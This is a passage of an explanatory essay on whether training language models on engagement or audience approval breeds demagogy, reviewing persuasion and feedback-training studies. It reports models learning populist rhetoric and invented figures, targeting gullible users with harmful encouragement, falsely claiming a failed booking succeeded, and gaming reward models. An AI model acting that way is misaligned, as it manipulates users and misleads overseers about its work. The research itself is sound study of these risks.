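Much of the disagreement disappears when we distinguish switching an algorithm on from switching it off. Meta's researchers switched one off and found no effect, and switching X's off had no effect either. If the algorithm has already led people to follow certain accounts, a chronological feed will keep showing them those accounts' posts. But the X users for whom Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on had previously chosen to avoid it, so they may have differed from other users. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other measured characteristics, but couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

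The results on hostility probably depend more on which posts each study changed. Whether the algorithm was switched on or off can't explain them, since switching X's algorithm on didn't increase affective polarization. A chronological feed replaces many kinds of post at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile posts, cut exposure to them by 91% in one group, and recruited people whose feeds already contained some politics, so their study had a better chance of producing a measurable effect.

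All of these experiments also changed the feeds of a small number of people while the rest of the platform stayed the same. If ranking rewards hostility, politicians and activists will learn to write more hostile posts, which will then appear in chronological feeds too. Milli and colleagues point out that neither their audit nor Meta's experiments could measure this effect. It could be larger than any effect in the table, but researchers would probably have to change the ranking for a whole community to find out.

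### From choosing posts to writing them

A company could train a language model on the same kind of score that X uses to rank posts, replacing the probability of a reply or a share with the probability that the user continues the conversation or returns the next day. The score would still miss the irritation of users who don't complain, and it could still favour responses that people don't value on reflection.

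The evidence on sharing applies less well to chatbots. Someone who shares an attack on the other party also shows friends which side they are on, but a private conversation with a chatbot has no such audience. If people share hostile posts for this reason, hostility may get a chatbot much less engagement than it gets a politician on X. The evidence is more relevant to a model that writes public posts, which people can share in the same way.

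Ragebait should also work differently in a chatbot. A user who gets angry at a stranger's post on X can stay on the platform to argue with the stranger, but a user offended by a chatbot's own claim might blame the chatbot and leave. Engagement training therefore seems more likely to favour attacks on people the user already dislikes, which is closer to what demagogues do.

The largest difference between a feed and a language model is that a feed can only choose among existing posts. X gathers a few thousand candidate posts for each request and shows about 35. If no candidate post blames immigrants for a late bus, the feed can't show one that does. A language model can write that post on demand, adapt it to one reader, and do the same for a subject that no politician has exploited. However, a feed can also show posts by real demagogues, whom a model's safety training may discourage it from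 imitating.

Human writers also slow the process down. A politician may need months to notice that attacks get more replies, and may then refuse on principle to make them. When a developer trains a model on engagement, the training directly reinforces whatever increases it, and the model then behaves that way with every user.

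## Training experiments in which language models learn from audience approval

Several research groups have trained language models on an audience's responses and measured what changed. El and Zou came closest to testing whether such training selects demagogic tactics. They trained models to win votes, sales and likes, and counted populist phrases and invented figures in the models' messages before and after training. Language models played the audience, so the results are better evidence of what this kind of training can select than of what real voters would reward.

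### Two speeches for every candidate

El and Zou presented their study at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They used Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are small by current standards, at about 8 billion parameters each. The election task used real biographies of candidates for the US Congress, 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing.

For each biography, the model wrote two one-paragraph campaign speeches, reasoning privately before each. Its instructions were to make the speech as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography. Twenty simulated voters then read both speeches, wrote down their thoughts and voted for one. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all twenty voters, with a different character description for each. The two descriptions that El and Zou print are of film characters: Dorothy from Kansas and a bitter Shakespearean actor from *Galaxy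 Quest*.

The voters' instructions described an election between two candidates, but both speeches were based on the same biography, so the experiment mostly tested wording and emphasis.

El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. The first was rejection fine-tuning on the speeches that most of the voters preferred, including the reasoning behind each one. In the second, which they call text feedback, they also trained the models to predict what each voter had written about the two speeches, so that the models could learn which parts had worked. They made a single pass through the training data with each method.

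Finally, each trained model competed against its untrained version on the 1,024 new candidates. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked every speech for charged populist language, such as "take back", "fight for the people" and "the system is broken". It also checked for disinformation, which El and Zou defined as any number or statistic not in the prompt.

### What changed in the speeches

| Model and training method | Vote share against the untrained model | Populist speeches | Speeches with added figures |
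|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 26.7% → 30.0% (up 12.5%) | 5.7% → 7.0% (up 22.3%) |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% (up 11.9%) | 5.7% → 7.2% (up 26.8%) |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 23.0% → 24.5% (up 6.2%) | 5.1% → 6.4% (up 26.2%) |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% (up 8.5%) | 5.1% → 6.4% (up 26.2%) |

The changes are small in absolute terms. Qwen's share of populist speeches rose from 26.69% to 30.01%. This is the reported 12.5% increase, and it amounts to about 34 more speeches out of 1,024. The 22.3% increase in disinformation amounts to about 13 more speeches.

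The study's abstract combines results from different models, which makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 12.5% more populist rhetoric and 22.3% more disinformation. The 4.9% gain comes from Llama trained with text feedback, whose populist rhetoric rose by 8.5%. The other two figures come from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.41 points in vote share. The abstract also mixes units, since the vote share gain is in percentage points above an even split and the other two figures are relative increases in much smaller shares. The sales figures also combine two versions of Llama, but the social media figures all come from one version of Qwen.

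El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. Populism rose again, by 19.3% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average. It fell by 12% in one version of Qwen but rose by 8% in the other and by 2% in both versions of Llama. Training on audience approval therefore increased populism more reliably than disinformation.

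Some of these differences could be due to chance. El and Zou report how much the results varied when GPT-4o checked the speeches three times, but not how much they would vary if the models wrote new speeches. The untrained models give a rough idea of that variation. Untrained Llama scored 23.0% for populism in the main experiment and 20.9% in the repeat, and the audience can't explain the difference because the model hadn't yet learned from it. That 2.1-point gap is about as large as the increase from training Llama in the main experiment. Qwen's rise of 3.3 points is about 1.7 standard errors if the two sets of speeches are treated as independent samples, slightly short of the usual threshold for significance. The better evidence is that populism rose in all eight comparisons across two models, two training methods and two audiences, although some of those comparisons share a baseline.

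The social media task gave less consistent results. The models wrote posts about news articles, and the simulated users chose which of two posts to like. Under text feedback, the share of Qwen's posts that contained invented figures rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. One post reported 80 deaths in a bombing in Pakistan when the article gave the toll as at least 78. Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same training, and it also fell with the demographic audience. Llama still gained likes, so competition for approval doesn't always lead to more falsehood.

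### What the checks could detect

The populism check covers only part of the first component of demagogy, the division between the people and the elite. In the survey experiments, appeals to the people won votes, but attacks on the elite did not on average. The check combines the two, so it can't show which one the training increased.

One example in El and Zou's paper looks more like demagogy after training. Before training, the model described a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, it had him standing against "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", which replaces a boast with an accusation against an enemy. El and Zou did not count hostility to opponents or minorities separately, so their results don't show how common such changes were. They also did not measure exaggerated threats or claims that only the candidate could solve a problem.

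Human annotators tested each check on only 20 messages. For populism, they agreed with GPT-4o on 18 and judged that it had wrongly flagged the other two. The sample had only ten non-populist speeches, so GPT-4o wrongly flagged a fifth of them. If that rate held for all non-populist speeches, the true populist share would have risen from about 8% to 12.5%. Both shares are lower than the measured ones, but the relative increase is larger. Ten speeches are far too few to estimate the error rate, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the percentages.

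The disinformation check detects only added figures, which are a small part of how demagogues lie. It counts a speech as disinformation if the model adds a correct statistic from its general knowledge, but not if the speech falsely accuses an opponent of corruption without citing a number.

### How much did the simulated voters like populism?

The selection formula gives a way to check these results. Suppose that selection alone explains Qwen's rise from 26.69% to 30.01%, and that the trained model reproduces the mix of winning speeches exactly. The populist speech must then have won a fraction s of the pairs that contained one speech of each kind, where

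s = ½ + (0.3001 − 0.2669) / (2 × 0.2669 × 0.7331) ≈ 0.585

The simulated voters would therefore have preferred the populist speech in about 58.5% of mixed pairs. The same calculation gives 54% to 55.5% for Llama in the main experiment and about 59% to 66% for the two models with the demographic audience.

Real voters seem less enthusiastic about populist messages. In the pooled survey experiments, combined populist messages had an advantage of about 4 points, equivalent to winning 54% of contests, and Dai and Kustov detected no advantage. The obvious explanation is that GPT-4o mini favors populist phrasing more than people do.

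But majority voting could produce much of the same gap. El and Zou kept whichever speech won most of the 20 votes, and taking the majority exaggerates a slight preference. If each voter independently had a 52.4% chance of choosing the populist speech, it would win about 58.5% of the pairs, splitting ties evenly. The votes were certainly not independent, because one model simulated every voter and all of them read the same two speeches. If all 20 voters always agreed, each would have to choose the populist speech 58.5% of the time. The actual rate is presumably between 52.4% and 58.5%, a range that includes the human estimate of 54%. The simulated voters may favor populism more than people do, but the results can be explained without assuming that.

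On the same figures, populism probably contributed little to Qwen's success. If a populist speech has an advantage of 8.5 points over a plain one, making 3.3% more of the speeches populist raises the win rate by 0.085 × 0.033, or about 0.3 points. Qwen's win rate rose by 2.4 points, so most of the gain must have come from other changes, such as clearer or more vivid writing. Llama's results fit this, since it gained more votes than Qwen with a smaller rise in populism. A campaign could probably have had most of the competitive success without the loss of alignment that El and Zou found alongside it, a trade-off they call "Moloch's Bargain".

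The models may also have become more populist for reasons other than selection for populism. Selection for livelier writing could have brought populism with it, as Belyaev's selection of foxes for tameness also produced floppy ears. Or training a model on its own speeches might shift its style regardless of which speeches the developer keeps. Training another copy on randomly chosen speeches would test for this, but El and Zou compare the trained models only with untrained ones.

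### Can language models stand in for voters?

El and Zou tested their results on people only in the sales task. They recruited 40 participants online, kept the 38 who passed attention checks, and showed them 49 pairs of product descriptions, one from Llama before training and one from Llama after text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the simulated customers' 55.9%.

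The test shows that training on a simulated audience can improve a model's appeal to real people. El and Zou somewhat overstated the statistical certainty of this result by treating the 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging the same 49 pairs. A larger problem is that the test covers product descriptions, which don't involve party loyalty or cause offence. It also didn't examine whether people liked the misleading descriptions in particular. OpenAI's service refused to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on election messages but accepted El and Zou's jobs for sales and social media, where a company has just as much reason to exaggerate.

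Political scientists have begun to check simulated respondents against real ones. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published conjoint experiments, the design that Dai and Kustov used, on topics including immigration, climate agreements and the gender of political candidates. They replaced each human respondent with a language model given that person's demographic description and the same profiles. They tested five models, including GPT-4o mini.

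On average, the simulated respondents chose each feature about as often as people did, and they usually got the direction of an effect right. They were much less accurate about its size, with a typical error that was often larger than 5 percentage points, about the size of a typical effect in such experiments. They were even less reliable for subgroups, and no model met the standard for reproducing individual people's choices. The answers also varied between models by more than statistical error would explain. Hung and colleagues regard this performance as an upper bound, because the models may have learned the published results during training.

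None of the six experiments tested populist wording. If the errors for such wording are similar in size, they would exceed the effect of populism on real voters. A simulated electorate could then easily have the wrong preference, and repeated training would amplify the mistake.

Research on other tasks gives more reason for caution about simulated audiences. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested whether a language model could rewrite news to appeal across party lines. It matched 176 simulated Republicans one-to-one with real participants, and found that the rewriting worked but that the simulation overestimated how well. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) scored simulated users on how closely their behaviour and feedback resembled real people's. The best simulation scored 76.0 out of 100, compared with 92.7 for humans. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators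 for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing body of work finding that models playing users are too predictable, cooperative and tidy.

GPT-4o mini's simulated voters are a poor test of demagogy because the model follows an instruction to read both speeches carefully and has no experience of broken promises. El and Zou acknowledge that it may also prefer writing that resembles its own. Human participants in the 15-country experiment reacted badly when a message blamed immigrants. It's unclear whether simulated voters would react the same way, because El and Zou didn't report reactions to scapegoating.

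### When the audience takes sides

El and Zou's voters had no assigned party. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when nearly everyone who gives a model feedback supports the same party.

The researchers started with two copies of a model and 500 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys on which Democrats and Republicans disagreed. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and 50 synthetic users compared them. For one copy, 90% of the users were Democrats and 10% were Republicans. For the other, the proportions were reversed. Each user preferred the answer with the most support in their party and rejected the one with the least. The researchers then trained each copy to favour the preferred answers.

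These synthetic users were formulas based on real survey results, so the experiment didn't depend on a language model's ability to imitate a voter. But they were more uniform than real partisans. If 55% of Democrats chose an answer in the survey, every synthetic Democrat preferred it.

On 160 new questions, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers 40.9% of the time, compared with 20.6% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. Törnberg and colleagues repeated the whole procedure five times for each model. In every run, the copy trained mainly by Democrats gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats than the other copy's.

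The effect sometimes spread to subjects the feedback had not covered. When the researchers removed an entire policy area, such as foreign policy, from training, the two copies of Qwen still differed on at least a third of the questions about it. The effect spread less in the other models, and in Mistral it appeared mainly on economic policy and welfare. A company could therefore shift a model's position on an issue even if it kept political feedback on that issue out of the training data.

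Some of the differences between copies may be random, because the researchers never trained two copies on the same audience to measure how far they diverge by chance. A smaller experiment on pooling allows a rough estimate. Copies trained on separate audiences disagreed on 31.9% of questions. Disagreement fell steadily as the researchers replaced more of each audience with users from the general population, reaching 3.8% when both copies learned entirely from the general population. Random divergence therefore seems small, at least in the one very small model used for this test, with a single run at each level of pooling.

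The strength of training mattered as well. With a lower learning rate and half as many passes through the data, the copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Mistral disagreed on only 3% to 4% of the questions. Törnberg and colleagues describe the 90/10 split as a stress test and don't claim that commercial chatbots have audiences this lopsided.

Audiences may still become more lopsided over time. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the chatbot Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. Törnberg and colleagues built a simulation in which 5,000 users choose among four models and each model learns from its own users. Small initial differences between the models grew when users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback.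 Pooling the feedback or assigning it to models at random largely stopped this growth.

A model can take a side without being demagogic. For example, it can favour higher taxes on the rich, as many Democrats do, and defend that position calmly and accurately. The experiment recorded which option a model chose, but not whether the model attacked opponents or exaggerated dangers, so it provides no direct evidence that partisan feedback produces demagogy.

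Training on the approval of a partisan audience could, however, favour demagogic attacks that a mixed audience would not reward. Suppose that Republicans prefer a speech attacking Democrats to a plain one 60% of the time, while Democrats prefer it 40% of the time. In an evenly divided audience, the attack wins half of its comparisons, so training would not favour it. If 90% of the audience is Republican, it wins 58%, which is nearly the advantage that would explain the rise in Qwen's populism. Such preferences are plausible, because Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users often approved of attacks on the other side. A direct test would use Törnberg's audiences with El and Zou's speeches and count attacks on the other party.

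### Training on real likes

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) used approval from real people in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*. They collected about 227,000 Brazilian videos related to climate change and 2.8 million comments. Videos that made moral or emotional appeals received more likes per view than others, while those that relied on logic or cited authorities received fewer. Comments that expressed emotion also tended to get more likes.

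The researchers then trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 10% of comments with the most likes and another on randomly chosen comments. The second copy is the control missing from El and Zou's experiment, since it also learned to write YouTube comments, but from ones not chosen for their popularity.

Dong and colleagues estimated how many likes each generated comment would get by looking up the likes on the most similar real comment. By this measure, the copy trained on popular comments averaged 7.25 likes and the other copy averaged 2.20. No person rated the generated comments. The estimate is also less reliable for the copy trained on popular comments, because its comments resembled their closest matches less. Its average fell to 4.88 when the researchers averaged over the two closest matches instead of using one.

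Dong and colleagues also trained models on comments that accepted climate change and on comments that denied it. The accepting model averaged an estimated 3.23 likes, the denying model 1.91, and a model trained on extreme denial 2.37. The researchers warn that extreme denial can be highly engaging, but it scored higher only than ordinary denial, not than acceptance. On these figures, a system that optimized for likes across this whole audience would move away from denial, though it might learn to be more extreme if its audience were all deniers.

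This study shows more clearly than El and Zou's that the choice of training examples matters, but it is less informative about demagogic tactics because the researchers didn't count them in the generated comments. The popular copy may have learned something as simple as how long popular comments tend to be. When the researchers trained a Portuguese language model to predict which of two comments had more likes, it was right 88% of the time for random pairs but only 49% for pairs of similar length, no better than guessing. Some other models did much better on pairs of similar length, so likes depend on more than length.

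### Finding the users who reward manipulation

An average preference can also hide a small group of users whom a model learns to treat differently. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

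In one setting, users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. The model tended to agree with them before training, and afterwards it agreed strongly even with extreme views. This is sycophancy more than demagogy, but if a user already blames a minority for the country's problems, agreeing emphatically may amount to scapegoating that minority.

In another setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist about temptations such as drugs or violence. Williams and colleagues made 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that they rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Descriptions of these users included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this small group while giving everyone else suitable advice. A model that can recognize its audience can therefore learn a tactic that raises approval only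 among the people on whom it uses it, whereas the earlier calculation of how tactics spread required a tactic to raise approval on average.

Törnberg and colleagues found that models can learn to tailor their answers to a user's political party, though to varying degrees. They trained each model on a balanced mix of Democratic and Republican feedback that stated each user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to roughly a fifth of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3% to 4%. Pooling feedback from both parties may therefore prevent two models from diverging but still leave one model that answers users differently depending on their party.

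When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, harmful behaviour often declined but sometimes became subtler. In a travel-booking task, a model trained on unfiltered data learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. A model trained on filtered data learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change in the trained models. An audit that averaged over ordinary questions could also miss a model that had learned to use demagogic tactics only on receptive users.

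The experiments included no real users, and the researchers designed the feedback to reward manipulation. The results show that a model can find and exploit users who reward manipulation, if such users exist. They can't show how many real people would reward political manipulation, or how clearly those people would reveal that tendency in conversation.

### Training on real users

Companies have since published results from training on real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of increasing engagement. Meta started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and developed 15 successive versions, each trained partly on conversations with the previous ones.

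Meta's main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. It also trained models to predict what users would do, including whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Meta used these two predictions to choose training examples by rejection sampling, the method behind El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning. It tested each new version on randomly selected users for a week. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by as much as 19.4% on a measure of how much active users engaged.

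Version 12, the exception, shows one limit of this kind of optimization. By the reward model's scores, it won 70.7% of its comparisons on user conversations, more than any successful version, but active users engaged with it 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that it had learned to score well with the reward model instead of pleasing people, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. Training on a simulated electorate can fail in the same way, and a campaign that trained heavily on one might end up with speeches that win votes from GPT-4o mini but not from people.

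*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 system called RLUF, whose developers trained a reward model to predict positive reactions from users of a live product. Positive reactions increased, but the developers had to counter the language model's tendency to exploit the reward in ways that made it less helpful and less safe.

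Meta's results show that optimizing a chatbot for engagement makes real people engage with it more, but they don't show whether it also makes the chatbot more demagogic. The main traits that Nie and colleagues tracked include length, emoji, positive sentiment, preachiness and unnecessary refusals, but not hostility toward groups or political opponents. The characters are also meant for entertainment and companionship, so politics may rarely come up.

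Meta's procedure could detect demagogic tactics with little modification. To stop superficial habits from spreading, Nie and colleagues compare how often each habit appears in preferred and rejected replies. If emoji are more common in the preferred replies, training is likely to increase their use, and the developers can intervene first. The same comparison would work for attacks on an out-group or exaggerated threats if developers could score them reliably. Using real users' choices would also avoid the main weakness of El and Zou's experiment.

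## How far AI conversations move political opinion, compared with human persuaders

A model that persuades simulated voters may not persuade real ones, so researchers have also tested AI persuasion on people. In the usual trial, a person rates their agreement with a political statement, talks for several minutes with a chatbot that argues for one side, and rates the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. These chats move opinions on policy by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, more than skilled human persuaders do by text. The effect is far smaller when the chatbot must fit its arguments into conversations about something else.

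### One conversation about one issue

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, which ran between December 2024 and May 2025 and involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

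Across all the conditions, a conversation moved agreement by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved agreement by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it about 3 points more than the message did. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

An earlier study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that neither interaction nor tailoring to the reader made AI messages clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Its result on tailoring nearly agrees with the larger trial's, but its result on conversation differs. The larger trial is better evidence on conversation because it had enough participants to detect a 3-point gap.

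### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models' size, instructions and training separately. The study's abstract gives some of the gains as percentages, but Hackenburg and colleagues also report each one in points, with its starting level:

| Change to the chatbot | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training (projected) | 10.6 points | +1.6 |
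| Information about the user | 8.5 points | +0.4 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 points | +2.3 |
| Reward model picks each reply, openly available models | 7.3 points | +2.3 |
| Reward model picks each reply, commercial models | 9.8 points | +0.6 |

Information about the user made little difference. The researchers gave the model the user's opinion and reasons, and also trained models on data that included age, ideology and party, but no version added more than a point. Tailoring arguments to each user may therefore matter less for persuasion than many people fear, although it could still help a chatbot avoid offending users.

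The reward model is the most relevant part of the study here because it selected replies for their effect on real people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far the user's opinion would move. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

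Commercial models gained much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be because the models' candidate replies were more alike, which left the reward model with less variety to select from.

The researchers also fine-tuned open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, a method close to El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning. The fine-tuning added only 0.3 points, not distinguishable from zero. One likely reason is that some conversations succeeded because the user was easy to persuade, so the model was partly trained on arguments that weren't especially persuasive. El and Zou avoided this problem by showing two speeches to the same voters.

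Ordinary product updates can increase a model's persuasiveness more than any of these methods. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version. The two were probably the same size, so the difference presumably came from OpenAI's later training. OpenAI does not publish the details of that training, so outsiders cannot tell which part made the model more persuasive.

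### More claims, less accuracy

In each conversation, the model was told to use one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Providing facts and evidence worked best. Appealing to the listener's moral values, a standard recommendation in research on persuasion, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks questions and listens at length.

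To find out why facts worked, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

Many of the claims were wrong. GPT-4o checked them using web search and rated 81% as accurate overall, and professional fact-checkers validated a sample of its ratings. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. Using the reward model to pick replies also reduced the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

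The combinations of model, instructions and training that the researchers predicted would persuade best moved opinion by 15.9 points. They made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, though this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the simplest explanation is that a model running short of true evidence for its side keeps making claims, even if they are false.

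### Choosing between candidates

In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale of preference. Brewminate reports that Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over 2 points towards Trump. It also reports average shifts of about 10 points in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Americans may have been harder to move because they already knew so much about both candidates.

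Bailey and Torres describe the shift towards Harris as about four times the average effect of political advertisements. But a six-minute conversation takes about twelve times as long as a 30-second advertisement. A source quoted in Scientific American called the American result "not a huge effect".

Factual arguments again worked better than discussing the candidates' personalities, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* It also reports that the chatbots strengthened the views of people who already agreed with them but had more effect on opponents. Some of the facts the chatbots gave were wrong, even though the researchers had instructed the models to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in what models know and so spread "uneven inaccuracies". Demagogues present themselves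 as the remedy, so the weaker effect of discussing personalities is some evidence that these chatbots persuaded people by other means.

### Chatbots against paid and expert persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were paid for success. People took a ten-question quiz while a persuader, human or AI, pushed them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. They followed Claude's advice 67.5% of the time and the humans' 59.9%. Claude's advantage was larger when it argued for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%).

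Claude's advantage shrank by a point with each question, from about 13 points on the first to about 4 on the tenth. The decline came from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. After people had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed its later advice less often, which did not happen with human persuaders.

The same study tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, in a follow-up without new human persuaders. Overall, DeepSeek was not measurably more persuasive than the humans from the first experiment. The models in the study are old, and the human persuaders were ordinary online workers. The quiz was not about political values, so the study shows more about trust in a stranger's factual claims than about politics.

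In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report an experiment that began in August 2025. All four chatbots they tested moved views on immigration more than a video of a human advocate did. But the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, and the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words, so the human had much less time to make the case.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer contest, in which AI models and humans argued by text for the same ten UK policy positions. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and earned more the closer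 they came to the AI's results.

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. Ordinary online workers moved it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the tournament's best performers by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and study what it would have written in their place. Their average rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance. No individual persuader was reliably better than the AI.

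The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. A typical AI reply contained 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely. The human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts in most of their conversations, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

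This result is narrower than "AI beats the best human persuaders". The expert debaters typed about 34 words a minute, while people speak at roughly 150, so a politician on a stage or a canvasser on a doorstep can make claims several times faster. Their audience also hears a voice and sees a face. None of the human persuaders was a leader whom the participants already followed.

Most of the effect had also worn off five to ten months later. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. If the AI's effect had shrunk by 60% every month, roughly the first-month decline in the 2025 trial, only about 0.1 points would have remained after five months rather than 1.9. So some people apparently changed their minds for good, while most drifted back toward their earlier views.

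### From agreement to action

Demagogues often care more about getting supporters to act than about getting opponents to agree. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 UK adults, on whether chatbots can also get people to act. The chatbots tried to persuade people to sign a real petition on one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

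The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the two effects were essentially uncorrelated. Of the eight strategies compared in the second experiment, giving facts about the issue changed opinions most but produced the fewest signatures, raising the share who signed by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would sign raised the share by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. The mixture included emotional appeals and identity labelling, which presents an action as something a certain kind of person does.

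Opinions moved mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. This resembles the effect of populist candidates on turnout in Kustov and Dai's experiment. A model trained to get people to act, rather than to agree, would probably rely less on facts and more on emotion, identity and commitment. That would bring it closer to demagogy, though the differences between the strategies were small.

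Chatbots can also raise money. In the last experiment of the debater study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Compared with a control group, Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Claude had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, so facts can lead people to act when they are about the action itself. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect when people made a new decision about donating.

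### When nobody has agreed to a debate

Unlike people who open a chatbot to plan a holiday, participants in these trials were paid to discuss an issue, and some knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. To study more ordinary use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, gave them four weeks to get used to the service, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups.

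Three groups used a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of the two had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The service ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.

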